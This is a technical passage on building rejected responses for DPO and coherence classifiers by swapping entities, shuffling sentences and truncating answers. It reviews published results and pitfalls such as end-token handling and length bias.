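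Changing only the first mention makes the loss compare the names as answers to the question, but it also makes the correct name less likely after the wrong one, as with the local errors in Natalia's problem. A program that picks one of the three mentions at random would therefore train recall in only a third of its pairs for this answer.

Changing every mention is harder to program. A search for "Alexander Fleming" finds only the first mention, while a search for "Fleming" could also change the name of a different Fleming. If the replacement is Marie Curie, any "he" or "his" that refers to Fleming has to change too. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) replaces a name throughout the passage that comes with a question. This took about 5.5 hours on one ordinary computer for two datasets with about 175,000 questions. *COFFEQA* (2026) uses a language model instead, with an instruction to also change the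 words that depend grammatically on the name.

### Where the replacement comes from

In summarization, the replacement name can come from a general list or from the article in the prompt. The model can often reject a name from a list simply because it isn't in the article, so these swaps are better for teaching it not to invent names. Rejecting a name from the article requires tracking who did what, which makes these swaps much better for teaching a model not to mix people up.

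Taking the replacement from the answer itself can reveal the edit. Howard Florey helped turn penicillin into a usable drug, so he is a more plausible wrong answer than Lister. But changing every "Fleming" to "Florey" produces a sentence in which Florey shares a prize with Howard Florey. The program would also have to change the original "Florey".

The types also need to be narrow enough. Kryściński and colleagues put people, places and institutions into one group, which turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". *CLIFF* (2021), an early method that trained summarizers with swapped names as negative examples, took each replacement from the article and required it to be the same entity type as the original name.

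The rule for changing a number should depend on what the number represents. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke change a whole number v by an amount between 1 and the larger of 10 and 0.2v, or add a digit at the end. This is sensible for a crowd of 500, which could become 450. But for 1928, the year penicillin was discovered, the change can be as large as 385. If the amount is drawn uniformly, about three in four upward changes would give a year after 2026.

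They trained a detector to mark wrong words in English translations from Sinhala, and measured its F1 score for each kind of edit. Opposites and changed numbers were easiest to detect, at 0.934 and 0.933, followed by swapped names at 0.916. Exchanged roles were hardest, at 0.804, because every word still has a counterpart in the source. The score for exchanged roles probably comes from only about 40 test sentences, but the explanation makes sense. A detector trained without the Sinhala text still ranked corrupted translations above correct ones 85% of the time, compared with 97% for the full detector. Many of the edits, which also included text from random sampling, could therefore be detected from the English alone.

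Many swaps may also be too easy for a language model even before preference training. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) compared correct summaries with swapped versions made using the rules of Kryściński and colleagues. On one news dataset, each of 14 models scored the correct summary higher in 85% to 99% of number swaps, 90% to 97% of name swaps and over 99% of pronoun swaps. Such swaps should be even easier for current models. DPO still gives each of these pairs full weight at the start of training.

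### Swaps that leave the statement true

Replacing a word with a different one can leave a statement true. Changing "London" to "England" makes the penicillin answer less precise but not false. Changing "shared" to "won" keeps the answer's last sentence true, because everyone who shares a prize has won it. Exchanging Fleming and Florey in that sentence also keeps it true, because each man shared the prize with the other.

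An example in *CLIFF* may have this problem. The original summary is about an owl found in Flintshire, and the swap replaces Flintshire with Bettisfield, another place named in the article. Bettisfield is a village in the historic county of Flintshire, so if the owl was found there, the negative example is true and more precise than the original.

Names from the same article are harder but also riskier, because the article may connect them to the same event. A program can reduce the risk with a list of alternative names and a database of which places contain which. *Beyond Fluency* deliberately exchanges medical terms that mean the same thing, which preserves the answer. A corruption program could use the same list of terms to identify replacements to avoid.

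Some edits more reliably make an answer wrong because the options exclude each other. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) swaps "left" and "right" in the conclusions of medical scan reports. If a tumour is only in the left lung, saying it is in the right one is wrong. The swap could still produce a true statement if the patient has tumours in both lungs and the conclusion mentions them separately.

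### Classifiers trained on swaps and tested on real errors

The best-known test of rule-made swaps comes from attempts to detect errors in summaries. Kryściński and colleagues took sentences from CNN/DailyMail news articles and changed names, numbers or pronouns, or added or removed negations. They used the unedited sentences and their paraphrases as correct examples. This produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them false, at very little cost.

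They used the examples to train FactCC, a classifier that reads an article and a summary sentence and decides whether the article supports the sentence. To test it, they hand-labelled 503 sentences written by ten summarization systems. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on correct sentences and the accuracy on incorrect ones, so guessing scores 50%.

FactCC scored 74.15%, while the same kind of classifier scored 51.51% and 52.07% after training on two human-labelled datasets for related tasks. So the swaps taught FactCC something about real errors, although part of its advantage may come from training on news articles. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved failures of common sense in the summaries, which people notice easily but which are hard to produce by rule.

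In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) repeated the test on CNN/DailyMail and on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They used the FactCC rules to make about 50,000 training examples for each dataset. One of their classifiers judged the summary as a whole. Another judged each grammatical link between two words, and a third did the same but learned only from labels for whole summaries. The last column shows results for the same classifiers trained on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries instead of swaps.

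| Classifier | CNN/DailyMail, new swaps | CNN/DailyMail, real errors | XSum, new swaps | XSum, real errors | XSum, real errors, human-labelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | 96.4 | 72.3 | 96.1 | 50.9 | 65.6 |
| Word links | 95.4 | 76.7 | 94.3 | 51.2 | 78.7 |
| Word links, summary labels only | 94.8 | 75.2 | 95.3 | 53.6 | 70.9 |

On XSum, all three classifiers were excellent at detecting new swaps but close to guessing on real errors. Each dataset has only about 500 real summaries, so small differences between the classifiers are unreliable, but the drop of over 40 points from swaps to real errors is too large to be noise.

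Goyal and Durrett blame a mismatch between the errors that swaps create and the errors that summarization systems make. The swaps mostly changed names and noun phrases, but in the 100 summaries they read from an XSum system, 60% of the errors added information that was not in the article. CNN/DailyMail summaries stay closer to the article, and their errors often come from joining two sentences badly. One summary put two boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. Swapping names rarely produces such a mistake, but it does teach a classifier to check names against the article, which may explain the better scores on CNN/DailyMail.

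Errors in the starting texts, as well as the swaps, may have contributed to the XSum result. Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that 75% of XSum's reference summaries contain unsupported claims, and they appear to have used those references as correct examples. If so, the classifiers were trained to accept the kind of error they were tested on finding.

Goyal and Durrett also tried producing errors without rules. They trained classifiers on low-ranked outputs of a paraphrasing model, which they expected to contain more natural errors. These classifiers scored at least 95.9% on new XSum examples of the same kind but only 51.6% to 54.2% on real errors. Training on the human-labelled examples worked much better on XSum, even when none came from the system under test. However, the best classifier trained on them scored only 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail, well below the classifiers trained on swaps.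 Matching the errors to the task seems to matter more than whether a person, a model or a rule supplied them.

### Preference training with swapped entities

*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) uses swapped entities as part of the rejected responses in DPO. A program uses a recognizer to find the entities in a correct summary and chooses which to change, and a language model supplies a "close but different value" for each. In most variants, the model also paraphrases one or more sentences and adds unsupported details.

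They trained Qwen2.5 models to summarize and used GPT-4o to measure faithfulness, the share of a summary's statements that the article supports. These scores are for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters.

| Errors in the rejected summaries | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None injected | 0.73 |
| Swapped entities | 0.71 |
| Swapped entities, light additions | 0.77 |
| Swapped entities, heavy additions | 0.71 |
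| Swapped entities, light and heavy additions | 0.74 |

Swapping entities alone brought no improvement. The best result came from also adding unsupported details to a small part of the summary, but Lakara and colleagues did not test those additions without the swaps, so the swaps may have contributed nothing. The gain is also uncertain, because in the paper's fuller table the best score is 0.77 ± 0.04 and the score after supervised training is 0.75. For the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, DPO was no more faithful than supervised training.

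The choice of replacements may be part of the reason. The prompt gave the language model a list of entities but not the article, so most of the new values probably did not occur in the article and were easy to reject. Training also used a β of 0.5, a high value at which easy swaps would soon stop contributing to training. A run with names from the same article and a lower β would be a better test of typed substitution.

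*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) takes its replacements from the prompt, which contains two accounts. The task is to extract statements that agree or conflict between the accounts, or that appear in only one. Most rejected answers are a small model's errors, but a program can also build them from the wrong items in the two accounts. For example, when the task asks for a conflict, the program can use a pair of statements that agree. The method also avoids rejected answers that are much longer or shorter than the correct one.

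Another option is to change the prompt and leave both answers unedited. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares training methods, one of which is DPO with negated prompts and the original answers as the rejected responses. If the prompt becomes "The capital of France is not", then "Paris" is rejected and another city is chosen. A model trained only on negated prompts could learn to avoid the most obvious answer even when the prompt isn't negated. Including the original prompts, with "Paris" as the chosen response, would make the model's answer depend on the "not".

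## Shuffled text as a negative example for coherence

Shuffling the sentences of a correct answer breaks the links between them but leaves each sentence intact, unlike swapping a name, which damages one sentence. The rejected text therefore has the same words and length as the original. The aim is to teach coherence, meaning that each sentence follows naturally from the ones before it. The idea is older than DPO, and most of the evidence comes from models that score texts instead of writing them.

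### Which shuffles break a passage

Take this four-sentence passage:

> (1) Maria put a cake in the oven. (2) Tom phoned from Madrid. (3) They talked for so long that the cake burned. (4) She threw it away and bought a pie.

| Rule | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all sentences | 4, 2, 1, 3 | "She" and "it" come before Maria and the cake |
| Swap neighbours 1 and 2 | 2, 1, 3, 4 | Still a good story |
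| Swap neighbours 2 and 3 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | "They" comes before Tom |
| Swap neighbours 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | Maria throws the cake away before it burns |
| Shuffle blocks of two | 3, 4, 1, 2 | "They" and "the cake" refer to nothing |
| Replace a sentence with one from elsewhere | 1, "The museum opened in 1902", 3, 4 | Maria has nobody to talk to |

The sentences in the passage can be arranged in 23 other orders. In 19 of them, a word such as "they" or "it" comes before the thing it refers to. In three more, the references are in order, but the cake goes in the bin before it burns. The last one, in which Tom phones before Maria starts baking, is acceptable, so using it as a rejected response would penalize a coherent text.

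A full shuffle therefore produces a false reject once in 23 tries here, and a random neighbour swap once in three. Smaller changes make harder examples but also more wrong labels. The risk also depends on the kind of text. Five tips for sleeping better make sense in almost any order, so shuffling them mostly produces good answers. A program can at least check which step uses which result when mathematical steps are reordered, but there is no such check for prose.

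Similar rules can corrupt whole turns of a dialogue. In *User Satisfaction Estimation with Sequential Dialogue Act Modeling in Goal-oriented Conversational Systems*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) started from dialogues that had satisfied the user. They deleted or shuffled several exchanges, or replaced one of the system's replies with one from another dialogue. Some deletions do no harm. For example, a conversation about booking a table is still complete without the final "thanks" and "you're welcome".

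They used the damaged dialogues to pre-train a model that predicts user satisfaction. On one set of English dialogues, its F1 score was 60.2 with all the pre-training, 58.8 without the deleted and shuffled exchanges, and 57.3 with no such pre-training. The validation set had only about 100 dialogues, so the 1.4-point gain from deleting and shuffling is weak evidence that these rules help.

### Learning coherence from pairs of sentences

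The standard test for a coherence model is the shuffle test, which Barzilay and Lapata introduced in 2008. The model scores an article and a shuffled copy, and it passes if the original gets the higher score. Guessing would succeed half the time. Researchers usually take the articles from the Wall Street Journal and make 20 shuffled copies of each. Most also train their models on such pairs.

One difficulty is that training can cover only a tiny share of the possible shuffles, since ten sentences already have over 3.6 million orders. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2019), in *A Cross-Domain Transferable Neural Coherence Model*, avoided this by judging two sentences at a time. Ten sentences make only 90 ordered pairs, nine of which are real neighbours. The training loss is

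$$\max(0,\ \eta - f^{+} + f^{-})$$

where f⁺ is the model's score for a sentence and its real successor, and f⁻ is its score for the same sentence followed by a random one. The loss reaches zero once the real pair leads by the margin η, which the researchers set to 5. The score for a whole article is the average over its neighbouring pairs.

The random sentence always comes from the same article. A sentence from another article might differ in topic or style, and the model could learn to detect that difference instead of incoherence.

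The best version passed the shuffle test on 95.5% of pairs, compared with 88.7% for the best earlier model. It found the original position of a single removed sentence only 33.8% of the time. When trained only on Wikipedia articles about people, it still averaged 85.5% on the shuffle test across articles about plants, institutions and celestial bodies, and articles from the Wall Street Journal.

Xu, Saghir and colleagues also compared the model's scores with the flags that mark Wikipedia articles in need of rewriting. Among articles of 2,000 to 6,000 characters, the flagged ones averaged 0.56 and the others 0.79, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). Among longer articles, the averages were 0.60 and 0.64, a difference that could easily be chance. Articles can also be flagged for poor style, so this is only a loose check against human judgement.

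### What a high score on shuffled text shows

The main criticism is that a model can get very good at detecting shuffles without getting good at judging coherence. Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (2020) with five models trained on shuffled Wall Street Journal articles. They gave the models 20,680 pairs of news translations, one human and one machine, and counted how often the human translation scored higher. In a smaller survey, participants had mostly judged the human translation more coherent.

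| Model | Shuffled articles | Articles with three neighbouring sentences shuffled | Human against machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.6 | 53.9 | 51.8 |
| Neural entity grid | 84.4 | 56.7 | 54.8 |
| Neural entity grid with word vectors | 88.5 | 58.2 | 49.3 |
| Sentence-pair model of Xu, Saghir and colleagues | 91.8 | 66.3 | 48.7 |
| Unified model | 93.2 | 67.3 | 43.4 |

The entity grids track which people and things each sentence mentions, and the unified model combines several kinds of information. The unified model was the best at detecting shuffles but the worst at comparing translations, where it scored the machine's version higher more than half the time. Even within the training task, accuracy fell sharply when the damage was small (middle column).

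The translation test is a little unfair, however. As Mohiuddin and colleagues point out, both translations keep the sentences in the same order, so the models had to judge something that their training never varied. The translations also differ in more than coherence. For example, one machine translation in the survey contains untranslated words.

Summaries make a better test. On summaries made by extracting sentences from news articles, the two best shuffle detectors agreed least with human rankings, scoring 0.35 and 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The three entity grids scored between 0.52 and 0.70. On summaries written in new words, the unified model did about as well as the grids, but that comparison used only 60 pairs.

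Retraining the models on real translations raised the unified model's accuracy from 43.4% to 77.4%. Two others gained seven to nine points, and the two simplest got slightly worse. So the unified model could learn the distinction but had not learned it from shuffled articles. It may have learned to recognize machine translation more than incoherence, though its agreement with human rankings also rose, from 0.78 to 0.83.

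In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) made the same criticism by showing how easy the test is. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a general language model, on shuffled articles. After ten minutes of training on one processor, the model scored 97.8%, a new record. They argue that it had most likely learned features specific to shuffled text. The score alone doesn't prove this, because a model that could measure coherence would also score well.

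They therefore propose testing models that have never trained on shuffled text. A language model can be tested without training by counting the text it gives the higher probability as its choice. Probability is normally a poor measure of coherence because it also depends on sentence length and rare words, but the original and shuffled texts contain the same sentences, so most of these effects cancel. GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019, chose the original Wall Street Journal article 91.2% of the time. However, results were erratic across model sizes, with the smaller GPT-2 scoring 47.2% on the same articles and the larger one 73.2%.

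### Shuffling blocks instead of sentences

Laban and colleagues also made the test harder by shuffling blocks of several sentences while keeping the order within each block. In a text of 20 sentences, shuffling single sentences can break all 19 transitions, but shuffling blocks of five can break only three.

| Sentences per block | People, Wall Street Journal | GPT-2 medium, Wall Street Journal | GPT-2 medium, legislation | GPT-2 medium, Reddit stories |
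|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 98.7 | 89.5 |
| 3 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 |
| 5 | 94.0 | 85.3 | 94.5 | 53.8 |

(The 95.3 in the first row comes from the block experiment. The paper doesn't explain why it differs from the 91.2 in the main test.)

People did about equally well at every block size, although the larger blocks took 40% more time. The paper's summary compares people's score of 95% with the model's 78%, but the 78% is an average over three kinds of text, and people read only news. On news, the gap at five sentences per block is about nine points. Each human score is based on only 100 articles.

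The advantage of shuffling blocks for preference training is that most of the rejected text still reads well, so a model has to learn to detect the few places where it doesn't. But shuffling blocks also increases the risk of false rejects. For example, the sections of a long answer about three different cities could be in any order.

### Whether harder shuffles teach more

Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, kept shuffling as the only source of negative examples but tried to get more out of it. They fine-tuned XLNet, another general language model, in three ways. The simplest compared each article with one shuffled copy. The next compared it with five copies at once, using the loss

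$$-\log\frac{e^{f^{+}}}{e^{f^{+}}+\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{f_j^{-}-\tau}}$$

where f⁺ is the score of the original, f⁻ the scores of the copies, and τ a margin.

The full version made 50 shuffled copies of each article, scored them with the current model and trained on the five that scored as most coherent, which are called hard negatives. Training on them directly was unstable, so this version also used a second, slowly changing copy of the model and a queue of 1,000 earlier negatives.

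They then tested the models on tasks other than detecting shuffles. In each task, the model had to give the better text of a pair the higher score.

| Training | Shuffled news | Summaries rated by people | News with an inserted sentence | Right or wrong story ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified model | 94.1 | 46.3 | 67.2 | 49.4 |
| XLNet, only the final scoring layer trained | 71.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 51.7 |
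| XLNet, one shuffle | 98.2 | 64.8 | 92.0 | 71.8 |
| XLNet, five shuffles | 98.6 | 66.9 | 92.8 | 72.8 |
| XLNet, five hard shuffles | 98.6 | 67.2 | 93.4 | 74.6 |

The second and third rows are the best evidence that shuffled text can teach something more general. Both use the same language model and shuffled articles, but training changes the whole model only in the third. Accuracy rose by 10 points on summaries and 20 on story endings, although neither task involves shuffled sentences. The unified model trained on the same articles got almost none of this benefit, so the result seems to depend on starting from a strong general model.

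Harder shuffles added much less. Switching from five random shuffles to five hard ones added 0.3 to 1.8 points on the last three tasks, which is within the variation between runs. On pairs of texts written by language models, the full version's agreement with people was 0.47, compared with 0.84 among the people themselves.

Using hard shuffles also risks treating an acceptable order as a negative example when the text is short. If a text has ten or more sentences, 50 random orders will rarely include an acceptable one. But the story about Maria has only 23 shuffles, and a program that picks the most coherent ones would probably select the acceptable one.

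The researchers also tested the full model on coherent texts with one or two changed words. It detected every wrong pronoun, such as "he" for a woman, and 96% of wrong tenses, but only 78% of added negations that contradicted the text. This fits the way shuffling damages a text, since it separates pronouns from the people they refer to but leaves each statement unchanged.

Inserting a sentence from another article trains a somewhat different skill. When Jwalapuram and colleagues trained XLNet on CNN articles with an inserted sentence, it scored 57.9% on the human-rated summaries, compared with 66.6% after training on shuffled articles. On texts by language models, training with inserted sentences worked slightly better, with an agreement of 0.50 against 0.48. They suggest that order matters more for summaries because summaries of the same article have similar content, whereas continuations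 by different models often differ in topic.

### Adding generated sentences to the shuffles

In *CoUDA*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of damage. They took the first two to five sentences of 20,000 news and Wikipedia articles and shuffled the sentences in 5,000 of these texts. In the other 15,000, they replaced one sentence with a new one from a language model. The model was given only the text before the gap or only the text after it, so its sentence would fit one side and often clash with the other. They then scored the results for coherence with an existing evaluation model and discarded those below 0.5 as too easy, which left 10,889.

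They trained a classifier with 233 million parameters to tell the damaged texts from the originals. A text's final score is the average of its score as a whole and the mean score of its pairs of neighbouring sentences. The table shows the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between this final score and people's coherence ratings of 1,600 summaries.

| Negative examples | Correlation with human ratings |
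|---|---|
| Shuffled sentences | 58.2 |
| Sentence from another article | 59.4 |
| Generated sentence | 62.9 |
| Shuffled sentences and sentence from another article | 61.5 |
| Shuffled and generated sentences | 65.6 |

The combination did best, but shuffling alone came within 7.4 points of it. When the correlation was computed separately for each article's summaries and then averaged, the combination scored 60.0, slightly above the 58.2 for an evaluator based on GPT-4. The GPT-4 score is old, and current models may well do better.

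It was essential to limit the text given to the language model. When the researchers gave it the text on both sides of the gap and discarded none of its sentences, the correlation fell to 26.7. The sentences often fitted the passage, so the classifier learned to reject coherent text, and the drop is an unusually clear measure of the harm such false rejects can do.

Zhu and colleagues also retrained the hard-shuffle method of Jwalapuram and colleagues on the same kind of text. Its correlation was 47.7, compared with 58.2 for Zhu and colleagues' own classifier, which was trained on ordinary shuffles. The comparison gives the classifier an advantage, because the hard-shuffle model learned to rank pairs, not to give absolute scores. Still, the result suggests that the training objective can matter more than the difficulty of the shuffles.

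*A Novel Computational and Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023) also supports using several kinds of training example. It reports accuracy gains of 15% and 27% on two coherence benchmarks for a model trained jointly on tasks that cover cohesion, consistency and relevance.

These results answer part of the criticism. Training on shuffles can improve agreement with people, but a high score on the shuffle test doesn't guarantee it. *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?* (Steen and Markert, 2022) compared many measures and found a similar pattern. Most of the measures that best matched human ratings of summaries could also detect shuffled summaries, and one of them had been trained on shuffles. But some good shuffle detectors were close to random on the human ratings.

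### From scoring text to writing it

The negative examples have to be used to train the model that writes, either directly or through a reward model, because a coherence score doesn't by itself make a model write better.

Son, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Write with Coherence from Negative Examples*, did this directly. Their model continues a short story. Besides the usual likelihood term for the correct ending, its loss includes

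$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + d(a,p) - d(a,n)\big)$$

Here a, p and n are vectors for the story with the model's own ending, the correct ending and a wrong ending, and d is the distance between two vectors. The loss falls as the model's own ending moves closer to the correct one and away from the wrong one. The wrong endings came with the datasets or were taken from other stories, so the method resembles inserting a sentence from elsewhere, not shuffling.

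In a survey of 107 people, respondents preferred these endings to those of two other models, one trained with the likelihood term alone and one trained to avoid repetition. This held on both datasets, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the standard was low, and one of the preferred endings was "she puts the cards in the cards".

Preference training on shuffled text is rare. The clearest recent example is *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), which uses children's stories, news and Wikipedia articles. A third of its rejected texts have shuffled sentences, a third break off mid-sentence, and a third belong to a different prompt. The preference pairs train a reward model, which guides reinforcement learning. Because the three rules are used together, an improvement in the final model would not show how much the shuffling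 contributed.

No published experiment seems to have used DPO with shuffled long answers as the only rejected responses. For writing tasks, developers can instead compare complete answers. The *Index SLM Technical Report* argues that open-ended writing rarely has a single best answer, so a model should learn relative quality rather than imitate one answer.

The DPO loss also gives some reason to expect little from full shuffles. GPT-2 medium gave the original a higher probability than the shuffled version for nine out of ten news articles, so current models probably do so almost every time. Most of the training signal should come from the first few words of each misplaced sentence, because the rest of a sentence depends mainly on its own beginning. With many sentences out of place, small gains in the probability margin between the two versions add up quickly, and the pair soon stops contributing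 to training.

Swapping two neighbouring sentences or two blocks would keep a pair useful for longer, but someone would have to check that the new order is worse. Even then, the pair would teach the model to avoid misplaced sentences, which may not be the problem with its own long answers. An answer can contradict itself or drift off the subject even when its sentences are in a sensible order.

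## Truncated text as a negative example for completeness

In truncation, a program cuts a correct answer short and labels the shorter copy as rejected. Unlike shuffling, this removes part of the answer. The aim is to teach the model completeness, which means giving everything the prompt asks for before stopping.

A language model ends an answer by producing a special end token. Whether the model can learn anything about stopping from a truncated pair depends on whether this token follows the cut.

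### The margin for a truncated pair

Write the chosen response as (a, b, e), where a is the text before the cut, b is the text after it and e is the end token. The rejected response is (a, e). The shared part a cancels, as in any edited pair. If b₁ is the first token of b and b′ is the rest, the margin is

$$M = \big[\delta(b_1\mid x,a)-\delta(e\mid x,a)\big] + \delta(b',e\mid x,a,b_1)$$

The bracketed expression compares continuing with stopping at the cut. The last term has no counterpart in the rejected response and works like supervised training on the rest of the ending.

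If the rejected response has no end token, it consists only of a, which cancels entirely. The margin is then δ(b, e | x, a), which contains no negative signal, so the loss can fall only if the ending becomes more likely.

Suppose a program cuts Natalia's solution after "48/2 = 24 clips in May". At that point, the reference model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.90 and the end token 0.05. Training changes these to 0.94 and 0.01, and raises the log-probability of the rest of the removed ending by 0.30.

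| Contribution to the margin | End token after the cut | No end token after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Next token becomes more likely | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Rest of the ending becomes more likely | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| End token at the cut becomes less likely | 1.61 | 0 |
| Total | 1.95 | 0.34 |

When the truncated response includes the end token, over 80% of the margin comes from the decision not to stop. Without that token, the model still becomes slightly less likely to stop, because raising one token's probability lowers the others. But at the start of training, the downward push on the end token's logit is only 5% as strong.

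The end token also risks likelihood displacement, because the correct ending can lose probability as long as stopping early loses more. Without the end token, the loss depends only on the ending's probability, so this can't happen.

### End tokens, length limits and padding

If a pipeline stores the truncated answer as plain text, whether an end token follows it depends on the training code. Hugging Face's tests for TRL, its library for training language models, include a DPO example with the one-word answers "blue" and "green". The code adds an end token to both answers, then applies a length limit. A limit of one token removes both end tokens. EasyDeL, another training library, also appends an end token to every response.

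The length limit can therefore change what a pair teaches. Take a chosen response of 600 tokens and a copy cut after 300.

| Limit on response length | Chosen response | Rejected response | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | Complete | 300 tokens and end token | Teaches the model to continue at the cut and to stop at the real end |
| 400 tokens | First 400 tokens | 300 tokens and end token | Teaches the model to continue, but never to stop |
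| 300 tokens | First 300 tokens | The same 300 tokens | None, because the responses are identical |

Padding can also remove the end token from the loss, which is harder to notice. Training code adds padding tokens to shorter responses so that all rows in a batch have the same length, and a mask keeps the padding out of the loss. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, TRL uses the end token as padding if the model has no padding token. This is safe if the mask is based on the length of each response. But code that masks every copy of the padding token would also mask the real end token, leaving the pair without a negative signal.

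This mistake might not show up in the training logs. TRL records how often the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, and that figure rises as soon as the ending becomes more likely, with or without the end token. It is better to print one processed pair and check that the last unmasked token of the rejected response is the end token.

Short responses can also disappear. In *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, the user jdebaer describes this happening in TRL 0.16.0. One option kept only the last 1,024 positions of each row after padding. If an answer was very short, those positions could all be padding, so the mask was all zeros and the log showed an undefined value. This is more likely to happen to truncated responses than to their longer partners. According to the current documentation, people who write their own batching code should truncate before padding.

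### Where to cut

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital, currency and official language of Brazil, and the chosen answer is "The capital is Brasília. The currency is the real. The official language is Portuguese." The table shows three ways to remove part of this answer and one way to shorten Natalia's solution.

| Removed part | Rejected response | First difference | Recognizable from the last few tokens? |
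|---|---|---|---|
| From mid-sentence on | The capital is Brasília. The currency is the | "real" or end token | Yes |
| From a sentence boundary on | The capital is Brasília. The currency is the real. | "The" or end token | No |
| Final answer | 48/2 = 24 clips in May; 48 + 24 = 72 clips altogether | "The" or end token | Yes, if every complete answer closes with the same phrase |
| Required middle part | The capital is Brasília. The official language is Portuguese. | "currency" or "official" | No |

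A mid-sentence cut is easy to recognize from grammar alone. A competent model almost never generates a stop token after "the", so pairs with this kind of rejected response teach it very little about completeness. When a real answer ends mid-sentence, the usual cause is a limit on output length, which this training can't fix.

A cut at a sentence boundary is more useful than one mid-sentence, because the model has to compare the answer with the prompt to see that text is missing. However, the shorter answer is worse only if the prompt requires the missing part. For example, if the prompt asks who discovered penicillin, an answer cut after "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928" is still complete. Labelling it as rejected teaches the model to add details nobody asked for.

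Removing the final answer from a worked solution mostly teaches the model a format. The solution to the Natalia problem contains the total of 72 before its last line. If every chosen solution ends with "The solution is", the model can get all these pairs right by checking for that phrase. This may help when an automatic grader looks for the phrase, but it doesn't improve the model's reasoning.

Removing a middle part avoids an obviously cut-off ending, but the loss then penalizes the wrong tokens. Suppose the correct answer gives a country's capital, currency and official language, in that order, and the rule removes the currency. The loss makes "official language" less likely right after the sentence about the capital, although a complete answer could give the language second and the currency third. The mistake is the end token after "Portuguese", since the currency is still missing. A mask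 could restrict the rejected response's penalty to that token. *Every FLOP Counts* describes a similar mask for pairs with the same reasoning but different formatting, where only the formatting counted towards the loss. Nobody seems to have tried such a mask on omissions.

### Longer answers as a side effect

The rejected response in every truncated pair is the shorter one, so a model can rank all the pairs correctly by preferring longer responses. Training against each truncated response also lowers the probability of stopping, and only the end token of the chosen response raises it.

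Even a small difference in length between chosen and rejected responses may be enough to make a model's answers much longer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on human-labelled pairs. In a set of dialogues, the chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data. In the dialogue experiment, most of the growth came within the first tenth of the first pass through the data, and the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, did not improve after that. Truncated pairs differ more in length, and the rejected response is always the shorter one, so the effect could well be stronger.

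A correlation between length and the model's implicit reward may not show up in the training pairs. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation on those pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the model's own answers.

R-DPO corrects for length by adding α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to βM inside the logistic function, where |y| is a response's length in tokens. With α = 0.01 and 100 tokens cut from the rejected response, the initial gradient weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27. In ordinary data, this shifts weight towards pairs where the shorter response won. At similar average response lengths, R-DPO improved win rates by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. A truncated dataset has no pairs where the shorter response won, so R-DPO would only reduce the weight of every pair, most of all those with the largest cuts.

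Another correction, from a method called SimPO and available as an option in TRL, divides each response's log-probability by its length. With truncated pairs, the shared beginning then no longer cancels. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 50, each shared token gets a weight of 1/100 − 1/50 = −0.01, while each token of the missing ending gets +0.01. The loss therefore pushes the log-probability of each token in the correct beginning down as hard as it pushes that of each token in the ending up.

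In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) propose LD-DPO, which multiplies the log-probability of every token beyond the shorter response's length by a number α between 0 and 1 to reduce those tokens' influence. On general chat data, answers were 10% to 40% shorter than with DPO and scored better.

They attribute DPO's length bias to its loss being more sensitive to the response with the lower probability, which is usually the longer one. This argument is weaker than it looks because it concerns sensitivity to the probabilities themselves. The log-probabilities of the two responses have equal weight in the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues give. A simpler explanation is that a longer response has more tokens whose log-probabilities can change.

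LD-DPO is also a poor fit for truncated pairs. It discounts the extra tokens, which are the missing ending that the pair should teach the model to write. At α = 0, the loss only compares continuing with stopping at the cut, so the model learns to write more without learning what the ending should contain.

Truncating both responses is a different technique. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) describes running DPO on only the first tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, and reports that the model can still write full answers. These truncated responses should not have an end token, since it would reward the model for stopping partway through a good answer.

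Preference training doesn't have to favour long answers. *Index SLM Technical Report* reports success at length control with its instruction-following pairs. Truncation needs similar data to offset a preference for length, such as pairs of equal length or prompts for which the shorter answer is correct.

### Omitted words in translation

The closest evidence that omissions work as negative examples comes from machine translation, where systems often leave out part of the source text by mistake. According to *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (2022), they omit words more often than they add them.

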